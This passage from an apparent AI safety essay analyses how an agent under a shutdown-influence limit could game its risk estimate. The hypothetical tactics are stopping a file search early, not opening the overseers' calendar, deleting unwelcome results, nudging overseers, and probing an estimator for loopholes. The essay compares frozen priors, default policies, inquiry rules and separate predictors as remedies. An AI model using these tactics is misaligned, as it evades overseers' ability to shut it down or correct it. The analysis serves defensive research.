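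He et al. also had two copies of a model debate each question. With debate, none of the 18 slopes for forecasts differed significantly from zero, but most of the slopes for papers were larger than with ordinary reasoning.

Entrenchment was associated with worse forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Settings with a slope near zero tended to score slightly better than 0.25, and settings with a slope near 0.04 tended to score worse. The researchers did not find this association for papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy. The association doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the errors, since something else about a setting could produce both. On average, reasoning still moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth.

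### What the slope leaves open

The beliefs in these measurements are probabilities that GPT-4o assigned at each step of the models' reasoning, not probabilities the models reported themselves. GPT-4o was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the slope may measure how far the reasoning persuades a reader. Two people who scored small samples in the same way agreed well with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, but they were also judging the text as outside readers.

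Random errors in GPT-4o's scores would push the slopes down, so they wouldn't explain the positive ones. If it scored an early belief too high by chance, the next change would look too small. A more serious worry is that later steps may have influenced its early scores, because its instructions presented all the steps together. Suppose two chains of reasoning both start at 50%, and one ends at 80% and the other at 20%. If GPT-4o had seen the endings, it might score the starting points at 55% and 45%. The higher starting score would then go with the rise and the lower one with the fall, producing a positive slope even though both chains started at 50%.

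A positive slope could also arise because a model's initial forecasts are underconfident. If events that it puts at 60% happen 80% of the time, good reasoning should usually raise its forecast. But a positive slope is linked to worse forecasts, which is evidence against underconfidence as the main explanation, at least for questions about future events.

He et al. studied how models' beliefs changed during reasoning and left the search for outside evidence to future work. The models didn't choose their evidence, which is the biggest gap in applying the results to a shutdown limit. They also had no stake in the answer. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

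An agent can have a slope of zero and still be engaging in wishful thinking. If it lowered every credence by 3 percentage points, the drop would appear in the constant and the slope would be zero. The agent that deletes failed simulation runs would have a negative slope over most of the range that matters, since its credence would fall by about 6 points from 10% and about 19 points from 40%. A test for self-serving changes should therefore measure the average change at each starting credence, especially just above the limit, where an agent gains most from a small drop.

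## Freezing the prior and other ways to govern the estimate

Measuring the shutdown-influence limit by a frozen prior, a probability distribution the designers fix before deployment, might make it easier to govern an agent with some control over its own credence. The limit can ignore whatever the agent learns about an action, or it can apply once, at the start, to the agent's whole policy. It isn't enough for the agent to start from the fixed distribution and update it by Bayes' rule, because the agent that stopped reading after 527 files did that.

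### A fixed number for each action

Suppose the designers use the frozen prior to give each action a permanent estimate. Action X, archiving the old logs, gets 10%, and action Y, restarting the server tonight, gets 4%. Nothing the agent reads, asks or deletes can change these estimates, so it can't gain permission by choosing its tests. It also has no reason to avoid reading the overseers' calendar, because it has the same actions available whatever it finds, and free evidence can't hurt an agent in that position.

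The drawback is that good evidence doesn't count either. The limit still forbids X even if the agent reads all 1,000 files and finds no marked entry, which means X is certainly harmless. It also still permits Y if the agent opens the calendar and finds a review tonight, although Y would then certainly change the overseers' decision. An agent that cares only about the update would restart the server during a review it had just read about. This would happen in 40 of 1,000 situations, no more often than with an agent that never looked, but overseers would still have good reason to object to a rule that permits interference the agent knows about.

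The numbers also depend on how the designers describe an action. "Archive the logs" has a 10% chance of changing the decision, while "archive the logs if a search of every file finds nothing" has no chance. A list that included the longer description would let the agent use its evidence after all. But the agent could then propose "archive the logs if a search of 527 files finds nothing", which the limit would also permit. Once descriptions can include conditions, the designers are judging plans instead of single actions.

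### One limit for the whole policy

A whole-policy limit judges plans directly. Before the agent has learned anything, it must choose a policy that satisfies

P(the policy changes the overseers' decision, by the frozen prior) ≤ 0.05

The agent may then use its evidence in any way the policy allows. The table compares this limit with the ordinary updated limit, which applies to the agent's credence when it acts. The counts are out of 1,000 situations, 100 of which have a marked entry.

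| Policy | Archives the logs | Changes the decision | Whole-policy limit | Updated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every file and archive if there is no entry | 900 | 0 | Permits | Permits |
| Read 527 files and archive if none has an entry | 947 | 47 | Permits | Permits |
| Read every file, and archive in half of the cases with an entry too | 950 | 50 | Permits | Forbids |
| Archive without reading | 1,000 | 100 | Forbids | Forbids |

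Under the whole-policy limit, the agent gains nothing by choosing weaker evidence. It can get at most the 900 harmless situations plus 50 harmful ones, and a full search achieves this. The agent also has no reason to refuse evidence, because its policy can always ignore the result.

But the third policy in the table is alarming. The agent tests X perfectly, finds a marked entry in 100 situations, and tosses a coin to decide whether to archive the logs anyway. It knowingly interferes in half of the bad cases, and the limit permits this because a 10% chance of a marked entry makes the overall risk only 5%. Overseers who thought the chance of a marked entry was 30% would put the risk at 15%.

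The whole-policy limit also works only if the agent keeps to its original plan. If the coin toss means leaving the logs alone, the agent could toss again. If it recalculated the 5% from what it now knows, it would be following the updated limit instead.

A clear advantage of the whole-policy limit is that a single 5% covers the whole deployment, so an agent can't take fifty separate risks of 5% each. If the designers measure influence from the start, the agent also can't evade the limit by persuading the overseers early in small steps, because the limit counts those steps and the archiving together.

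Imposing both limits rules out the coin toss, since the agent would act at a credence of 100%. But the search of 527 files still passes, with a total risk of 4.7% and a credence of just under 5% when the agent archives the logs. For a single decision about a fixed fact, the updated limit already implies the cap on wrong permissions, so the whole-policy limit adds nothing. Both limits also allow the agent to restart the server without opening the calendar, since the risk of doing so is 4% by either measure.

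### What a default policy would have learned

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of an envelope to describe another way to put an estimate out of the agent's reach. If people tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence that function. If they tell it to maximise the one that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. They could instead tell it to maximise the one that would have been there in an hour if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

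The general method needs a default policy, which the agent doesn't have to follow. For each possible environment, the designers work out what the learning process would have concluded under that policy. The agent then averages these conclusions, weighted by its posterior over environments. For a credence, this gives

measured credence = the sum, over environments, of P(environment given the agent's evidence) × (the average credence the default policy would reach in that environment)

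Armstrong and colleagues show that this makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The comparison agent in their gridworld used this method with a default policy of going straight to the mother, so it pursued whatever she would have said.

Suppose the default policy is to leave the overseers' timetable alone and read every file. An agent can then no longer benefit from persuading the overseers to decide early, because the default policy would still have found a marked entry in 100 of 1,000 situations. The measured credence stays at 10%, so the limit forbids X.

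The method stops the agent from controlling what it estimates, but the agent can still control how much it finds out by choosing a weak test. After reading 527 files and finding nothing, the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the default search would have found an entry. The measured credence is therefore 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 0%, or 5%, and the limit permits X.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example with the same gap. A robot hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to people with wristbands. It gains 1 point for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband, and loses 1 point each time it checks an ID or a human has to correct its decision about a wristband. The human checks 1% of customers. Half of the customers are adults, and judging a customer's age by their looks gives the right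 answer two thirds of the time. Giving wristbands only to people who look adult earns the robot about 0.5 points per customer, and giving them to everybody earns 0.99, so it gives them to everybody.

Armstrong and O'Rourke then score each drink by whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's ID. The robot now gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. But it still never checks an ID, because checking would lower its total score. It judges by looks, so about a third of the people it serves are underage.

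### The cost of a default policy

A default policy can also exclude evidence the agent has from the limit. Suppose the default is to read the first 600 files. If none of them has a marked entry, the credence falls to 40/940, or about 4.3%. An agent that reads further and finds an entry in file 800 knows that archiving the logs will change the decision. But the default policy would have stopped before that file, so the measured credence is still 4.3% and the limit permits X.

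A shorter default search causes the opposite error. If the default is to read 500 files, the credence after finding nothing is 50/950, or about 5.3%. The limit then forbids X even if the agent has read all 1,000 files and knows that none of them has an entry.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, warn of the same drawback for agents that learn rewards. An agent that uses this method may ignore a real correction from its user if the user wouldn't have made that correction under the default policy. If overseers told the agent "you're wrong, we do read those logs", their message might have no effect on the limit. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method is unsuitable where people need actual control over the agent.

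Their alternative uses random checks. In the concert example, a drink affects the robot's score only if the customer is among the 1% whose ID a human checks. The robot can't influence which customers are checked and usually doesn't know whether a given customer is one of them, so it acts as though any customer might be. Overseers could similarly audit a random sample of an agent's actions, as long as the agent couldn't predict or influence which actions were chosen.

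To use a default policy, the designers must choose it in advance, say how long it lasts and decide which tests it includes. They also need a model of how the overseers would behave under it. Everitt and colleagues think an agent can learn such a model if the same stable causal mechanisms produce people's responses in the real and hypothetical cases, though the calculation can take a lot of computing power. For a shutdown limit, the designers would also have to define "decision" and "influence". Armstrong and colleagues make a similar point about an instruction to ask a parent, which requires someone to define "asking" and "parent".

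An agent under this method also keeps an incentive to gather information. Everitt and colleagues consider this mostly desirable, but point out that the agent might forcefully interrogate its user. If the agent presses its overseers to say what they would have done, it could change how they act afterward.

### Correcting the average and the estimator

Armstrong and colleagues also give an algebraic way to make a process unriggable. Before each action, the agent forecasts how far the action will shift its average conclusion and subtracts that shift from every possible result. The leading question about the logs lowers the average credence from 10% to 4%. The correction adds 6 percentage points to the credence after either answer, so "we won't need them" gives 6% instead of zero, and the limit forbids X. A neutral question doesn't shift the average and would still get permission 90% of the time,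 so an agent that wants to archive the logs now prefers the neutral question.

The other answer leads to 106%, which isn't a credence, but this does no harm if the limit depends only on whether a number exceeds 5%. More seriously, the correction misses balanced exchanges and weak searches, because neither shifts the average.

A simpler remedy for agents that corrupt their own estimates could be to have them judge plans by the estimator they have now. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues study agents that judge future outcomes by their present reward function rather than the one they will have later. If an agent under a shutdown limit plans to delete unwelcome simulation results and then archive the logs, its present estimator still puts the risk at 10%, so it has no reason to delete the results.

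An agent's behaviour depends on how it accounts for changes to its reward function, as Everitt and colleagues illustrate with a gridworld. The agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by, and the agent can also alter the reward function. An ordinary agent makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collects both. An agent that judges outcomes by its present reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks. If that agent instead plans as though it will never change, it neither avoids the user nor alters the reward function, and ends up collecting diamonds.

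Designers would want the last kind of agent, so that the overseers could correct a bad estimator without the agent resisting. But the result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. An estimate of shutdown influence may not meet this condition, because overseers might read the estimate when deciding whether to shut the agent down.

### Rules about inquiry

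None of the remedies that use new evidence stops the agent from acting on a weak test. A more direct approach is to regulate how the agent investigates. There seems to be little published work on such rules for a shutdown limit, but we can work out their main effects from the examples so far.

Designers could fix the tests beforehand. The crude check, for example, gives a reassuring result 60% of the time if X is harmless and 40% of the time if X would change the decision. The agent gets permission once reassuring results outnumber worrying ones by at least two. The table shows what happens if the designers choose the number of checks.

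| When checking stops | Chance of permission | Chance of permission when X changes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent's credence first falls below 5% | 94.4% | 44.4% |
| After exactly 10 checks | 58.6% | 16.6% |
| After exactly 50 checks | 81.8% | 5.7% |

Fixing the number of checks prevents the agent from stopping as soon as the results suit it. With only 10 checks, though, the limit forbids X in more than a third of the cases where X is harmless. Somebody with no interest in X would also have to choose the tests, because an agent that could register its own plan would register a search of 527 files. Preregistration stops scientists from picking favourable results afterwards, but this agent already counts every result and gains its advantage from the plan itself. Whoever chooses the tests can't foresee every action an agent might consider.

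Requiring the agent to run the best test it has the resources for would be more flexible. To decide which test is best, the agent could treat changing the decision as 20 times as bad as X is good, the ratio at which a 5% limit makes sense. It would then choose tests as a person who weighed the harm would, while the limit still governed its actions. Ranking tests only by how few wrong permissions they lead to would not work, because a test that never gave permission would always rank first.

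Let V be the value of X, and suppose each file takes the same small effort to read. By this standard, a full search is worth 0.9V before subtracting the effort of reading, and a search of 527 files is worth almost nothing. If the full search is worth the effort, so is reading each further file, and the agent continues until it finds an entry or runs out of files. Otherwise it leaves the logs alone. It never stops partway and archives them. Under the same duty, it would open the calendar before restarting the server.

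This duty depends on honest estimates of the effort a search takes. An agent that wants to archive the logs could exaggerate the effort needed for a thorough search, or increase it by deleting an index. It could also act before the arrival of evidence it would have received without searching, so the duty would have to cover waiting as well as searching.

The designers could also apply the limit to questions. Barrington recommends something similar for agents that learn by trying things out, because little is lost by absolutely banning the exploration of extremely harmful acts when those acts are rarely worth doing anyway. A 5% limit on questions would forbid the leading question, which changes the overseers' decision in 6% of situations. But the agent could still persuade the overseers early on in small steps, unless the designers added up the effects of those steps.

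The limit has a greater downside for questions than for Barrington's harmful acts, because asking the overseers is often the best way to learn what they will do. The limit could forbid even a neutral question because it might remind some of them to read the logs. The agent would then have to guess from files, which is less likely to influence anybody but may also give it less information. A limit on questions also doesn't stop the agent from searching too briefly or leaving calendars unopened, because reading fewer files influences nobody.

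The last of these rules penalizes the agent for any remaining risk below the threshold. Barrington's agent already faces such a penalty, because killing is bad as well as forbidden. All else being equal, it prefers the less risky of two acts even when both risks round to zero. Suppose the agent loses 2V whenever it changes the overseers' decision. The search of 527 files is then worth 0.947V − 0.047 × 2V, or about 0.85V, less than the 0.9V from a full search.

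But a fixed charge fails for the most valuable tasks. If another action is worth more than the charge, the agent again prefers a test that brings its credence just under 5%. The limit still applies to such an action, which is a reason to keep both. A charge that rose with the value of the task would avoid the problem, but it might give the agent an incentive to understate that value.

### Judging by the worst plausible theory

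The designers could also have a separate system make the estimate, as Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose. One version of their threshold rule uses a cautious estimate instead of the average. They compare it to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. If the committee relies on the member who predicts the most harm, it can't underestimate the risk.

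Some theories are more credible than others, so the system considers only the plausible ones. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then rejects an action if any remaining theory puts the risk above the threshold. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest remaining risk estimate is never below the true risk. This guarantee doesn't require independent data, so it can cover an agent that chooses its next test based on earlier results.

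For the old logs, one theory might have a 90% prior and predict no marked entry, while each of 1,000 others has a 0.01% prior and predicts an entry in a different file. For the guarantee to hold with 90% probability, α must be below 0.001%. An entry in any unread file then remains plausible, so the system rejects X until the agent has read every file. It would also reject the restart until the agent opened the calendar, because a review with a 4% probability is plausible too. The rule therefore blocks both weak tests and refusals to look.

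But α can be set too high or too low. At 1%, the system would immediately drop all 1,000 theories about marked entries and permit X before the agent had read anything. At a very low α, a channel of influence that no test can detect would remain plausible forever, so the system would never permit X. Bengio and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulated game. The system rejected almost every action when α was low, and when α was high it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed much like a limit on the ordinary posterior.

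The records the system learns from are another weak point. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm fit the evidence equally well while the recording works, so no amount of ordinary data will favour the correct one. But a low enough α keeps both theories under consideration. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the correct theory, the system can reject the first attempt.

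### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Later work tries to build an estimator with no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the probability is too high. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop a formal argument for the safety of the Scientist AI's central component, a predictor. They would train it to approximate a Bayesian posterior from a fixed dataset, without rewarding or penalizing it for the consequences of its predictions. It would therefore have no direct incentive to make predictions that lead to particular outcomes.

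The safeguard compares acting with abstaining, much as a shutdown limit does. It measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of harm and the probability of no harm. A rise from 1% to 2% therefore counts for more than a rise from 40% to 50%, although the second adds more cases of harm. A limit on changed decisions would give more weight to the second rise, so designers would have to adapt the measure.

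A predictor like this has no reason to prefer a low estimate of X's influence, but the agent still has one. If the agent reads 527 files and truthfully reports that it found nothing, an honest predictor with a 10% prior will also arrive at 5%. Early persuasion would also change an accurate predictor's estimate just as it changes the agent's own credence.

The predictor may handle selective reports better. Its training data record most statements as claims somebody made, not as facts. It could likewise treat "I searched the files and found nothing" as a claim by an agent that wants to archive them. How much it should discount the claim depends on how well it understands the agent.

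Bengio and colleagues' argument requires data that nobody has adversarially selected, and it doesn't cover hostile queries or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero, the organisation where Bengio and many of the co-authors work, adds that it doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes either. The central claim is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, which is unlikely to happen by chance. But a single mistaken estimate could let an agent hide the one log entry that would have led to its shutdown.

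An agent can also search for such mistakes. Suppose the estimator wrongly approves 2% of harmful actions, and its errors are independent. If the agent submits 100 variations of a harmful plan, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An exact Bayesian posterior would have no such errors to exploit, but a trained neural network only approximates one. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Barrington's vetoer has the same weakness.

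*AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding controls that are partly independent of the predictor. For a shutdown limit, the most useful addition might be to let the estimator choose the tests and read the files itself. The agent would propose archiving the logs but would not decide how thoroughly anyone searched them. It could still affect the result through the files it had written, the timing of its proposal and its earlier conversations with the overseers.

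The overseers could make the estimate themselves, and they know more than anyone about how they reach their decisions. But they can be wrong about what would change their minds, and the agent may control much of what they see. They would be in a stronger position if they chose which records to inspect before the agent told them what it had found.

### What each remedy blocks

In the table, weak tests and refusing evidence are the two ways in which the agent can exploit its choice of what to learn.

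| Remedy | Weak test | Refusing evidence | Changing the fact | Corrupting the estimate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number for each action | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Ignores everything the agent learns |
| Whole-policy limit | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks, if measured from the start | Blocks | Permits some interference the agent knows about |
| Whole-policy and updated limits together | Doesn't block | Doesn't block | Blocks, if measured from the start | Blocks | All actions share one 5% allowance |
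| Credence under a default policy | Doesn't block | Doesn't block | Blocks | Doesn't block | Ignores evidence the default would miss |
| Correcting shifts in the average | Doesn't block | Doesn't block | Misses balanced exchanges | Blocks, if the agent forecasts the shift | Needs honest forecasts |
| Judging plans by the present estimator | Doesn't block | Doesn't block | Doesn't block | Removes the motive | Some versions resist correction |
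| Tests fixed by the designers | Blocks, if thorough | Blocks | Doesn't block | Doesn't block | Can't cover unforeseen actions |
| Duty to run the best affordable test | Blocks | Blocks | Doesn't block | Doesn't block | Needs honest estimates of cost |
| Limit on questions | Doesn't block | Doesn't block | Blocks large steps only | Doesn't block | Discourages useful questions |
| Charge for remaining risk | Blocks, if large enough | Blocks, if large enough | Blocks, if large enough | Blocks, if large enough | Fails for very valuable tasks |
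| Worst plausible theory | Blocks, if α is low enough | Blocks, if α is low enough | Doesn't block | Doesn't block | May never permit harmless actions |
| Separate estimator | Blocks, if it chooses the tests | Blocks, if it chooses the tests | Doesn't block | Blocks direct changes, not selective reports | The agent can search for its mistakes |
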